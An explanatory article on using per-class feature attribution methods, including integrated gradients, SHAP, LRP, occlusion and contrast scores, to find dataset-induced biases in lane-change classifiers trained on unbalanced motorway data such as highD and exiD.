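# Per-class feature attribution for finding learned biases in driving-behaviour classifiers trained on unbalanced data

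## What does a driving-behaviour classifier read, and why are its classes unbalanced?

A driving-behaviour classifier is a machine-learning model that uses the recent motion of a vehicle and the traffic around it to assign the situation to one of a few classes. The most common kind predicts lane changes on motorways, so that an automated vehicle can slow down before another vehicle cuts in instead of braking afterwards. Researchers train these models on recordings of ordinary traffic, in which vehicles stay in lane almost all the time, so examples of lane changes are rare. A model can therefore perform very well overall but still be poor at predicting the lane changes it was built to predict. It can also come to depend on peculiarities of the few roads in the recordings. Researchers can look for this dependence with per-class feature attribution, which measures how much each input contributed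 to the model's score for each class.

### The task and its inputs

The standard task has three classes: change left, keep lane and change right. In *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers* (De Cristofaro, Hofbaur and colleagues, 2025), the model receives an observation window covering the last one to three seconds of motion. It predicts whether the vehicle will change lane within a maximum prediction time, between three and six seconds in the experiments, and if so to which side. The label comes from the part of the recording that is not given to the model. If a lane change follows within the maximum prediction time, the window is labelled with its direction, and otherwise it is labelled "keep lane".

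Research groups differ on when a lane change happens. De Cristofaro and colleagues date it from the moment the vehicle's centre crosses the lane line. *Multi-scenario highway lane-change intention prediction* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) and *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) both date its start from a sideways drift of at least 0.2 metres off the lane centre that continues for at least half a second. The choice affects how hard the task is, because most vehicles are already moving sideways one second before the crossing. A model with a short prediction horizon and crossing-based labels is therefore partly recognising a manoeuvre that has already begun.

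Other classifiers sort drivers by style or situations by risk. *Driving Style Recognition Like an Expert Using Semantic Privileged Information* (2025) divides driving into aggressive, moderate and conservative, and *V2V Spatiotemporal Interactive Pattern Recognition and Risk Analysis in Lane Changes* (2021) analyses the risk of lane changes. These classes can also be unbalanced. In *StyleDrive* (2025), a dataset of driving scenes labelled by style, 85.1% of the lane-following scenes are labelled "normal".

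The vehicle whose behaviour the model predicts is the target vehicle, which some papers call the ego or subject vehicle. It can have up to eight neighbouring vehicles. Two are in its own lane, the preceding vehicle and the following vehicle. Each adjacent lane can hold three more, called left preceding, left alongside and left following on the left, and likewise on the right. De Cristofaro and colleagues describe each neighbour by four numbers, its distance and velocity, each measured both along and across the road. The target vehicle's own position and velocity bring the total to 36 features per frame, so a one-second window at 25 frames a second holds 900 numbers.

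Many models also take acceleration and quantities that engineers derive from the raw motion. The gap is the distance along the road to a neighbouring vehicle, and relative speed is the difference between the two vehicles' speeds. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a target vehicle 30 metres behind a truck and gaining on it at 5 metres per second has six seconds. Shi and colleagues built 99 features for one set of recordings in this way, including short-term averages and distances to the lane boundaries. These quantities overlap. Manzour, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* that time to collision depends on relative speed, which depends on both vehicles' speeds. A model that relies heavily on time to collision may only be responding to the difference in speed.

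A neighbouring position is often empty, but the input still needs a number there. The choice of this number, the missing-neighbour code, can matter a good deal. Some feature sets, such as the one in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026), add a flag for each position that records whether it is occupied.

### NGSIM, highD and exiD

Three public datasets recur in this literature. The oldest is NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation), from a US Department of Transportation programme of the same name. In spring 2005, researchers filmed two Californian freeways with cameras on tall buildings nearby, as described in the Federal Highway Administration's *US Highway 101 Dataset* (2007) and *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset* (2006). They recorded 640 metres of US 101 in Los Angeles and about 500 metres of I-80 in Emeryville, for 45 minutes each, while rush-hour congestion built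 up. Software then extracted every vehicle's position from the video for every tenth of a second.

*The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes 60 recordings, 16.5 hours in total, made by drones hovering beside German motorways at six sites around Cologne in 2017 and 2018. Each recording covers about 420 metres of road at 25 frames a second, and the median vehicle stays in view for 13.6 seconds. The dataset contains 110,000 vehicles and more than 11,000 lane changes, 5,600 of which are visible from start to finish. The same paper reports 9,206 vehicles on NGSIM's two freeways and 0.45 lane changes per vehicle, or roughly 4,100 lane changes in total, compared with 0.10 per vehicle in highD. NGSIM's tracks also contain physically impossible accelerations and collisions that never happened, and Krajewski and colleagues advise against using the original tracks without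 cleaning them.

The highD team flew only in daytime, in sunny and windless weather, and almost entirely over stretches without ramps. *The exiD Dataset*, by Moers, Vater and colleagues, presents drone recordings of motorway entries and exits, which highD mostly lacks. According to *A reproducible approach to merging behavior analysis based on High Definition Map* (2023), the footage dates from 2021 and covers seven German sites, more than 16 hours and 69,172 vehicles. Many drivers at entries and exits have to change lane regardless of the traffic next to them.

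### Counting frames and counting manoeuvres

Class imbalance is a large difference in the number of training examples per class. The vehicles in highD drove for a total of 447 hours, or 1.6 million seconds, and made 11,000 lane changes. With a one-second horizon, each lane change marks one second of driving as "change", and the rest is labelled "keep lane". "Change" then covers 0.7% of the time. If left and right changes are about equally common, there should be about 290 "keep lane" windows for every left-change window and every right-change window, which is close to the 250:1:1 that Shi and colleagues report. At a three-second horizon, each lane change marks three seconds, and their ratio drops to about 80:1:1 for the same driving. The class prior, meaning each class's share of all examples before any features are considered, therefore depends partly on the researcher's labelling rule.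 In exiD, as Shi and colleagues prepared it, the ratio lies between 8:1:1 and 2:1:1.

The class imbalance looks much milder when counted by vehicle than by frame, since highD has one lane change for every ten vehicles. The counts differ because one manoeuvre produces many windows. Two one-second windows that start one frame apart share 24 of their 25 frames. In *From Observation to Prediction*, Abouras and Elias (2026) cut roughly 330,000 lane-change windows from highD at a one-second horizon. Given this overlap, those windows probably come from about 13,000 manoeuvres.

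The practice dates back to at least 2018, when Su, Muelling and colleagues, in *Learning Vehicle Cooperative Lane-changing Behavior from Observed Trajectories in the NGSIM Dataset*, shifted their windows one time step at a time "to make the most use of the data". They obtained around 60,000 lane-changing pieces and some four million car-following ones (the printed figure has a misplaced comma). *An Intention-driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-traffic Environment* (2025) starts with 307 lane-change episodes on I-80 and ends with 1,629 lane-change windows and 3,666 lane-keeping ones. The 1,629 windows still represent at most 307 independent lane changes.

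If a researcher shuffles all windows and sets a fifth aside for testing, nearly every test window has a near-duplicate in the training data, and the score partly measures memory. *DNC-IMM* (2026) avoids this by keeping each highD recording whole, with 43 for training, 5 for validation and 12 for testing. Shi and colleagues hold back entire sites, which is stricter. De Cristofaro and colleagues take one window per lane change and at most one lane-keeping window per vehicle track, then randomly discard lane-keeping windows until there are as many as lane changes. For a one-second window and a three-second horizon, that leaves 4,276 left, 5,241 right and 9,517 lane-keeping examples. Discarding windows is simple but can leave little training data. *X-TRACK* (2025) has 1,634 training scenarios left after balancing NGSIM in a similar way.

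### Why accuracy hides failure on the rare classes

Accuracy is the share of all windows that the model labels correctly. In a set of 25,200 windows with highD's one-second proportions, 25,000 show lane keeping, 100 show a left lane change and 100 a right one. A model that always answers "keep lane" is right 99.2% of the time but never finds a lane change. For comparison, a second model finds 90 of the 100 changes on each side, mistakes the other ten for lane keeping, and raises 50 false alarms per side.

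| Measure | Always "keep lane" | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Recall, change left | 0% | 90% |
| Precision, change left | undefined | 64% |
| Macro-F1 | 33.2% | 83.3% |
| Geometric-mean accuracy | 0% | 93.1% |

Recall is the share of a class's true examples that the model identifies. Precision is the share of the model's predictions of a class that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either one is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes, so 100 left changes count as much as 25,000 keep windows. (For the model that never predicts a change, the table follows the usual convention and sets the undefined F1 scores to zero.) Geometric-mean accuracy is the cube root of the product of the three recalls, so it is zero if the model misses one class entirely.

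The geometric mean and macro-F1 can diverge. The detector's 100 false alarms are only 0.4% of the 25,000 keep windows, so they barely change the recall of any class, and the geometric mean stays above 93%. But they make up more than a third of its lane-change predictions, which lowers macro-F1. Macro-F1 is probably more informative for a vehicle that would brake at every false alarm.

Shi and colleagues found the same effect in real data. They trained LightGBM, a method that adds up many small decision trees, on four sites of each set and tested it on the remaining sites. Their results at the shortest and longest horizons, in per cent, were as follows.

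| Recordings, horizon | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | F1 keep | F1 left | F1 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| highD, 1 s | 99.8 | 93.6 | 99.9 | 90.0 | 90.9 |
| highD, 3 s | 99.1 | 87.6 | 99.5 | 80.2 | 83.2 |
| exiD, 1 s | 96.1 | 90.0 | 99.0 | 85.1 | 86.1 |
| exiD, 3 s | 81.2 | 78.2 | 92.8 | 70.3 | 71.5 |

(The abstract gives 88.7% for macro-F1 on exiD at one second. The three class scores average to 90.0%, so the figure in the results table looks like the right one.)

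Always predicting "keep lane" would give an accuracy of about 99.2%, only 0.6 points below the model's 99.8%. Going from one second to three on highD lowers the model's accuracy by 0.7 points and its F1 on left changes by almost ten. Shi and colleagues say that the high accuracy largely reflects the imbalance. They obtained these scores after correcting for it. For highD, they generated artificial lane-change examples by interpolating between real ones until the training ratio was about 29:1:1, then gave the rare classes more weight in training and lowered the threshold for predicting them. Together these steps raised macro-F1 on unseen data by 25 percentage points on average.

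Accuracies from different papers are hard to compare for the same reason. De Cristofaro and colleagues report accuracies between 82.8% and 96.7% on highD, but these are not necessarily worse than 99.8%, because half of their test examples are lane changes and a model that always answers "keep lane" would get only 50%. In 2026 Manzour and colleagues reported average F1 scores above 95% over the last three seconds before the crossing. F1 is a better measure to report, but their labels differ from Shi and colleagues', so the two sets of results are not exactly comparable.

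### Learned bias

Even a high macro-F1 does not show why the model classifies lane changes correctly. A model has a learned bias when it relies on a feature because of how the data were sampled or recorded, and that reliance would fail on other roads or in other traffic.

HighD offers a plausible source of one. Of its 60 recordings, 37 come from a single site. Wang and Gao (2025), in *Lane Change Inconsistencies in the highD Dataset*, compared the 10,127 lane changes there by direction of travel. Five seconds after changing lane, vehicles heading one way were on average 0.50 metres per second faster than before, while those heading the other way were 0.39 metres per second slower. The mix of left and right moves was nearly the same in both directions, so it cannot explain the difference. Wang and Gao suspect that there are ramps just outside the recorded area, including an exit ahead of the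 slowing traffic that some drivers must move right to take. This remains a hypothesis, and the sites' exact locations are not public.

Suppose it is correct, and the exiting vehicles bunch up in the right-hand lane. A classifier that learns mostly from this traffic could treat a short gap to the right preceding vehicle as a sign of "change right". On a stretch without an exit, the same short gap is a reason to stay in lane, so the model would predict lane changes that don't happen. Test windows from the same site would not expose the problem, because short gaps do precede lane changes there.

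A per-class ranking orders the features by how much they contributed to the model's score for one class, and is meant to reveal such a reliance. If the gap to the right preceding vehicle ranked near the top for "change right", an analyst would have a specific suspicion to test.

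## How is a feature scored for one class?

Analysts build a per-class ranking from attribution scores. Each score measures how much one feature of one window contributed to one output of the model. The analyst has to choose both an output and a method for dividing it among the features. Most of the literature is about the method, but in a three-class model the choice of output can reverse the ranking.

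A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the three logits, here L for "change left", K for "keep lane" and R for "change right", into probabilities:

p(left) = exp(L) / [exp(L) + exp(K) + exp(R)]

An invented model with three features is enough to show how the scores differ. The features are the gap to the left preceding vehicle (a), the gap to the preceding vehicle (b) and the target vehicle's leftward speed (v). All three are standardised, so zero is the average value and one unit is one standard deviation. The logits are:

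L = 0.8a − 0.6b + 1.5v

K = 0.1a + 0.5b

R = 0.7a − 0.5b − 1.5v

In the window to explain, the left lane has a long gap (a = 1), the vehicle ahead is close (b = −1) and the target vehicle is drifting slightly to the left (v = 0.2). The logits are 1.7 for left, −0.4 for keep and 0.9 for right, which give probabilities of about 64%, 8% and 29%.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

Let f be the output to explain, for now the logit of "change left". The simplest score is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which f changes with feature xᵢ. In a neural network, one forward and one backward pass compute the gradients for all features. The method is useless for decision trees such as LightGBM's, because their output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

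A gradient measures sensitivity, which is different from contribution. The gradients of L are 0.8, −0.6 and 1.5, so leftward speed ranks first, but the vehicle's leftward speed is barely above average and added little to this logit. To get a contribution, the analyst multiplies each gradient by the feature's difference from a baseline, a reference input representing "nothing unusual". With a baseline of zero, the contributions are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the gap to the left preceding vehicle ranks first.

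This product, usually called gradient × input, fails where the output is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore zero, and so is the score, although increasing x from 0 caused the whole change in output. A driving model could easily have a flat stretch like this, for instance if gaps beyond 100 metres all had the same effect.

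Their solution, integrated gradients, takes the gradient along the whole straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

In the flat example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1. In general, the scores of all features sum to f(x) − f(x′), the change in output between the baseline and the input, so each score is a share of that change. This property is called completeness. In practice, the software averages the gradient over a finite number of points, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that this takes 20 to 300 gradient calls.

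A common baseline for images is a black picture, for which the probability of every object class is close to zero. In *Traffic Scene-Informed Attribution of Autonomous Driving Decisions*, Shi, Li and colleagues consider this unsuitable for a lane-change model, which divides the probability among only three classes. They instead search for a baseline where the probability of the predicted class is about 0.3. That is just below one third, so some other class must be more likely there. They also replace the straight line with a path that follows the network's internal representation of the traffic scene, because a straight line can cross regions where irrelevant features have large gradients.

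### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are features. The method starts with all features unknown, reveals them one at a time, and records how much f changes at each step. Since the change can depend on the order, the score is the average over all possible orders. For d features this equals:

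φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes feature i. The term f(S) is the model's output when the features in S keep their actual values and the others take values from background data, a set of reference examples. As *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) specifies, the class stays the same throughout, even if the model would assign a partly masked input to another class.

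This formula is attractive because it is the only one that satisfies three reasonable conditions. Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, list them as linearity (a feature's score for the sum of two models is the sum of its scores for each), symmetry (features with identical effects get identical scores) and efficiency (completeness, measured from the average prediction).

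Integrated gradients and Shapley values can still disagree. In an example adapted from Sundararajan and colleagues, suppose the logit for "change left" equals the smaller of two gaps, to the left preceding and left following vehicles, and that these are 1 and 3. On the straight line from zero to these values, the first gap is always smaller, so integrated gradients assigns it the full score of 1. With Shapley values, whichever gap is added second produces the whole change, so averaging over the two orders gives each gap 0.5. Both answers are reasonable, since integrated gradients reflects which gap limits the output and Shapley values reflect that both gaps have to be open.

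The main drawback of Shapley values is the amount of computation they require. The 36 features of a single highD frame have 2³⁶ subsets, or about 69 billion, and the model must process each one. SHAP, a toolkit that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, makes the calculation practical. Its KernelSHAP method works with any model and estimates the values from a sample of subsets by weighted regression. Its TreeSHAP method uses the structure of decision trees to compute the values quickly, so it is the natural choice for LightGBM.

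According to *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026), the SHAP values for one example sum to the difference between the model's output for that example and its average output over the training set. In a model with k classes, each feature has k SHAP values, one for each class. A value of 0.8 for the class "left" means the feature raised the "left" logit by 0.8 relative to the training-set average.

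### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Many lane-change models are recurrent networks, which read a window frame by frame and carry a memory forward. The most common type, the LSTM (long short-term memory), controls its memory with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much information enters, stays and leaves.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the logit of the chosen class backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides the amount assigned to each neuron, called its relevance, among the neurons that feed into it. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) uses three rules, one for each kind of operation in the network.

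1. Where a neuron s adds up weighted inputs, each input neuron j receives a share in proportion to what it put in, hⱼwⱼₛ / (Σ hⱼwⱼₛ + ε). Here h is the neuron's activation, w is the weight, and ε is a small number that keeps the denominator away from zero.
2. Where a gate multiplies a signal, the signal receives all the relevance and the gate receives none.
3. Where the memory updates itself, new memory = forget gate × old memory + new signal, and the two terms share the relevance in proportion to their size.

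The third rule gives less relevance to early frames. If the forget gate stays at 0.9, a signal from 24 frames earlier keeps a weight of 0.9²⁴, or about 8%. This is appropriate because the network's memory of that frame has faded by the same amount. The second rule is more questionable for finding biases. If a model used the gap to a neighbouring vehicle only to open a gate that lets the leftward speed through, LRP would assign all the relevance to the speed and none to the gap.

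Even so, the second rule does better than three other ways of splitting relevance between gate and signal. Arras and colleagues tested them on an LSTM that sorts film reviews into five classes, by deleting the highest-scoring words and measuring how much accuracy fell. The second rule did about as well as the best alternative methods, while the other three did hardly better than deleting words at random.

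LRP needs one forward and one backward pass per class, but it also needs a rule for every type of layer. In *Explainable Online Lane Change Predictions on a Digital Twin*, Wehner, Powlesland and colleagues (2022) applied it to a three-class lane-change LSTM and had to devise a new rule for layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals. The network's input has 196 numbers, made up of seven features for each of seven vehicles at four moments. To test the scores, they removed the highest-scoring features step by step from 2,315 windows, drawn evenly from the three classes. With an older rule, LRP did worse than random removal after nine steps. The new rule was much better, but integrated gradients still identified the influential features more accurately.

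Wehner and colleagues nevertheless chose LRP, because it was 10.47 times faster and they wanted to show explanations to a driver in real time. An analyst looking for learned biases doesn't need real-time explanations, so integrated gradients is probably the better choice for a network like theirs. LRP can also give different scores for two networks that produce identical outputs for every input, a weakness Sundararajan and colleagues point out. *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (2026) gives a version of the LRP rules for LSTM cells in networks that process changing graphs.

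### Occlusion

Occlusion is the easiest method to explain. The analyst replaces one feature with a reference value, runs the model again and records how far the output falls:

Oᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced)

For d features, this method takes d + 1 runs of the model. It works for any model and scores all classes at once. Each score is how much the class's output would fall if that one feature changed to the replacement value.

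But the scores need not sum to the logit. In the example where the logit is the smaller of two gaps, replacing either gap with zero lowers the logit from 1 to 0, so each gap scores 1 and the total is twice the logit. If the logit were instead the larger of two equal gaps, replacing either one alone would leave the logit unchanged, so both would score zero.

The replacement value can also cause problems. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) found that tests based on replacing values worked well for some classes and poorly for others. They suspect that classifiers associate certain replacement values, such as zero, with particular classes. This could happen in a driving model if zero also marks a missing neighbour. Replacing the gap to a vehicle with zero would then remove that vehicle from the input, and the model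 may have learned to associate an empty position with one class.

| Method | What it needs | Cost for one window | What the score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | A differentiable model and a baseline | One forward and one backward pass per class | Local sensitivity times distance from the baseline |
| Integrated gradients | A differentiable model and a baseline | 20 to 300 gradient calls per class | Share of the change in output since the baseline |
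| Shapley values | Any model and background data | Up to 2ᵈ subsets, fewer with SHAP | Average change when the feature becomes known |
| LRP | A neural network and a rule for each layer | One forward and one backward pass per class | Share of the output, as divided by the rules |
| Occlusion | Any model and a replacement value | d + 1 forward passes | Fall in output when one feature changes |

For real models, the choice of method noticeably affects the explanation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. For a linear model, however, the differences disappear. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) notes that integrated gradients and gradient × input both reduce to the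 weight times the distance from the baseline. With a zero baseline and no constant terms, the other three methods reduce to the same product. Any disagreement between rankings in the three-feature example must therefore come from the choice of output.

### The logit and its blind spot

Sarpong and Commey follow the convention of explaining the logit of one class. For the three-feature model, the contributions to each logit, and to two differences between logits, are as follows.

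| Feature | Left | Keep | Right | Left − keep | Left − right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, gap to left preceding | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| b, gap to preceding | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| v, leftward speed | 0.3 | 0.0 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 1.7 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.8 |

The gap to the left preceding vehicle ranks first for "left", but it adds almost as much to "right", so it hardly separates the two. A reader who saw only the ranking for "left" could easily conclude that the model predicts a left change because of the long gap on the left. The model favours left over right because of the leftward speed, which ranks last for "left", and it favours left over keep because of the short gap to the vehicle ahead. Each of the three features ranks first for one of the three outputs.

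A deeper problem with explaining a single logit is that a feature's contribution can change when the model's probabilities do not. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all three leaves every probability unchanged. Subtracting 0.7a from each logit in the example therefore keeps the probabilities the same for every window, but it lowers the contribution of a to "left" from 0.8 to 0.1 and moves the feature from first place to last.

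Wang and Wang (2022) used this argument against single-class explanations in *Why Not Other Classes?*. Setpal and Liu (2026) proved a version of it for image networks in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*. They showed that adding the same pattern to every class's attribution map leaves the prediction unchanged, and that subtracting one class's map from another's cancels the pattern. So a logit ranking depends partly on something that doesn't affect the model's predictions.

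The problem also occurs in practice. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) applied plain LRP to a photograph of a zebra and an elephant. The explanations for the two classes looked the same, and each highlighted both animals.

### Contrast scores

A contrast score is an attribution score for the difference between two logits, such as L − R. It takes almost no extra computation. Shapley values are linear, so the score for a difference is the difference between the two scores, as *Shapley in Context* (2026) notes in a study of financial text. The same holds for integrated gradients and occlusion if both classes use the same baseline.

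The number can also be read as a change in odds, because L − R is the logarithm of the odds p(left)/p(right). In the example, the leftward speed contributes 0.6, which multiplies these odds by exp(0.6), or about 1.8. Each of the two gaps multiplies them by about 1.1. Together, the three contributions give odds of 2.2 to 1, which matches the probabilities of 64% and 29%.

Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, apply integrated gradients to such differences in an image classifier. They also keep the two parts of each score, one for each class, so that a feature that does nothing can be distinguished from one that raises or lowers both classes' scores equally. When they compared beagles with English foxhounds, several visual patterns strongly raised the scores of both breeds and partly cancelled out in the difference. The left gap in the example behaves similarly,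 since it is evidence for changing lane in either direction.

In a test on 202 pairs of classes, removing the two patterns ranked highest by the scores shifted the difference between the logits more than removing random patterns did. The advantage over an ordinary single-class ranking was clearest for patterns that favoured the other class.

### Probabilities

An analyst can also explain the probability itself. Since the three probabilities always sum to one, a feature that raises the probability of one class must lower the combined probability of the others by the same amount, so its scores sum to zero across the classes. The Shapley values for the example show this, up to rounding. They are in percentage points, measured from the baseline of one third per class.

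| Feature | Left | Keep | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, gap to left preceding | 7.5 | −9.5 | 2.1 |
| b, gap to preceding | 10.9 | −15.2 | 4.4 |
| v, leftward speed | 12.0 | −0.8 | −11.2 |

The order for "left" is now v, b, a, the reverse of the logit ranking. The method, model and window have not changed.

Wang and Wang explain the new order using a weighted contrast, which is a feature's score for the target class minus a weighted average of its scores for the other classes. The weights are the other classes' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. For "left" in the example, "right" has a weight of 0.79 and "keep" has 0.21, and the weighted contrasts of a, b and v are 0.23, 0.31 and 0.54. Wang and Wang prove that, for gradient methods, the weighted contrast equals the feature's score for the probability, apart from a constant factor. A probability score is therefore also a contrast score,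 in which the model's predicted probabilities determine how much each of the other classes counts.

*Why Not Other Classes?* reports an experiment on bird photographs in which every region that counted against the second most likely species was blurred. That species' share of the top two probabilities rose from 29% to 41% when the regions were chosen using ordinary logit scores, and to 78% using weighted contrast. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the test in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* and got 46% and 76%, respectively. They had to correct an equation and a parameter value in the original, but the main results held up.

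For an unbalanced driving model, however, the probability has a serious disadvantage. Suppose we add 5.5 to the "keep lane" logit, so that at the baseline the model gives lane keeping 250 times the probability of a change to either side, which is roughly highD's ratio at a one-second horizon. This changes no feature's weight, and the constant cancels out of every logit and contrast score. But the probabilities for the example window become 3% left, 95% keep and 1% right, so the comparison is now almost entirely between left and keep. The Shapley values for p(left) fall to 0.9 points for a, 1.4 for b and 0.4 for v, which moves the leftward speed from first to last because of the class prior alone. Two studies that balance their training data differently could therefore publish different probability rankings for models that use the features in the same way.

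### All classes at once

Noé and colleagues object to scoring the classes one at a time at all, since the result is a set of separate explanations for what is really one distribution. Their alternative, the Shapley composition, gives each feature a single arrow in a space built from ratios of probabilities. With three classes this space is a plane, and the example fits it well. One axis can compare left with right, and the other can compare the two lane changes with keep:

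(L − R)/√2 and √(2/3) × [(L + R)/2 − K]

In these coordinates the arrow for a is (0.07, 0.53), the one for b is (0.07, 0.86) and the one for v is (0.42, 0). The two gaps push the model towards predicting a lane change but hardly affect the side it predicts, while the leftward speed affects only the side. An arrow's length measures the feature's overall strength, and its direction shows which classes the feature favours.

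Like the contrast scores, the arrows depend only on ratios between probabilities, so the class prior does not distort them in this example. They need a different sampling procedure from standard SHAP. The procedure Noé and colleagues use becomes slow with many features. It also assumes that the features are independent, but the gaps and speeds of neighbouring vehicles depend on each other.

Adding up absolute scores over the classes would be a simpler way to get one number per feature, but it discards the direction. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) advises against it for that reason. In the example, the sums are 1.6 for a, 1.6 for b and 0.6 for v, but they don't show that v is the feature that separates left from right.

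For most three-class driving models, the two contrasts left minus keep and right minus keep are probably enough. The third, left minus right, is the difference between them. Wang and Wang found that popular software often explains the logit even when the method was originally defined for probabilities, so a study should state which output it used. Which output to explain depends on the suspected bias. If an analyst suspects that a model treats a short gap to the right preceding vehicle as a sign that the driver is exiting, the relevant contrast is right minus keep. A high score for the "right" logit alone could come from a feature that raises all three logits equally and so has no effect on the prediction.

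## How do single scores become a ranking for each class?

Each attribution score applies to a single window, so to investigate a suspected bias across a whole class, analysts average each feature's scores over many windows and sort the features by the result. *NormLime* (Ahern, Noack et al., 2019) combines simple local approximations of a neural network into one ranking per class, and participants in its user study strongly preferred these rankings to other measures of feature importance. However, averaging involves several choices, each of which can change the ranking.

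### Which windows to average

To rank features for "change left", an analyst can average the attribution scores over the windows in which the driver really changed left, the windows that the model labels "change left", or all windows. If the model makes few mistakes, the first two sets are nearly the same. Their overlap, as a share of all windows in either set, equals F1/(2 − F1). LightGBM reached an F1 of 90% for left changes on highD at one second, which means an overlap of 82%. Shi and colleagues also trained an LSTM. Its F1 on exiD at three seconds was only about 63% for changes to either side, which means an overlap of about 46%.

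A small invented test set shows how much this can matter. In the three-feature model, the contrast between left and keep (left minus keep) is 0.7a − 1.1b + 1.5v, where a is the gap to the left preceding vehicle, b is the gap to the preceding vehicle and v is the leftward speed. The test set has 100 windows from a road with dense traffic in the left lane. The features contribute as follows.

| Windows | True class | Prediction | a | b | v |
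|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Left | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | Left | Keep | 0 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | Keep | Left | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 97 | Keep | Keep | −1.4 | −0.55 | 0 |

In the second row, a driver moves left although the road ahead is clear, and the model misses it. In the third, a vehicle drifts within its lane and causes a false alarm. The averages give four different rankings.

| Average over | a | b | v | Order |
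|---|---|---|---|---|
| True left changes, absolute | 0.35 | 1.10 | 0.45 | b, v, a |
| True left changes, signed | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.45 | v, a, b |
| Predicted left changes, absolute | 0.35 | 0.55 | 1.05 | v, b, a |
| All windows, absolute | 1.37 | 0.56 | 0.03 | a, b, v |

The last row is the least useful for finding biases. Almost all windows are lane keeping, so this ranking for "change left" mostly shows why lane-keeping windows are not left changes. For an analyst concerned about false alarms, predicted left changes are probably the best starting point because they include the false alarms. True left changes include the ones the model missed. With enough examples, averaging the correct predictions, misses and false alarms separately is better still.

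### Signed and absolute scores

Among the true left changes, the gap to the preceding vehicle has the largest effect in both windows, but its signed average is zero because its effects cancel out. *GLEAMS* (2024) averages absolute values to avoid this. The resulting ranking doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) points out that a feature can have a high mean absolute SHAP value without a stable direction.

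A suspected bias usually has a direction. For example, a short gap to the right preceding vehicle might make the classifier more likely to predict "change right". An analyst therefore also needs the signed scores, preferably plotted against the feature's value.

*CIMLA* (2023) uses the root mean square instead, which gives more weight to a few large scores. For a linear model with independent features of unit variance, the root mean square of a feature's scores equals the size of its weight. In the example, using the root mean square moves a (0.49) ahead of v (0.47) for the true left changes. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) mentions another option for ranking the features of a single example. The analyst ranks the signed scores, first flipping all the signs if the scores sum to less than zero. Features whose scores have the opposite sign to the sum then rank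 last, however large those scores are.

Absolute values cause a special problem for models with only two classes and a single output. If the model outputs p for "change", the probability of "keep" is 1 − p, and its gradient is the same with the opposite sign:

∂(1 − p)/∂xᵢ = −∂p/∂xᵢ

The absolute gradients for the two classes are therefore identical on the same windows, and so are the rankings. If a study of such a model reports different rankings for "change" and "keep", the whole difference must come from averaging over different windows. With three logits, the rankings can differ even on the same windows, because each logit has its own weights.

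### Frames, features and vehicles

A one-second window contains 25 values of the same gap, and the model may use them together. Suppose it detects that a vehicle is closing in by comparing two frames, with a weight of +0.1 per metre for the gap at the start of the window and −0.1 per metre for the gap at the end. If the gap shrinks from 35 to 30 metres and the background has a steady gap of 50 metres, the two scores are −1.5 and +2.0. Their sum, 0.5, reflects the five metres the vehicle has gained, which is what the model responds to. The sum of their absolute values is 3.5. It is therefore usually better to add signed scores over the frames before taking absolute values. If the suspected bias concerns timing, however, the frames should stay separate.

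The same choice arises for vehicles. Suppose the left following vehicle's gap and speed each contribute 0.4, and the preceding vehicle contributes 0.6, all from its gap. The preceding vehicle's gap is the top-ranked feature, but the left following vehicle is the top-ranked vehicle, with a total of 0.8. If the analyst adds absolute values instead, neighbours with many derived features, such as relative speed and time to collision, tend to rank higher.

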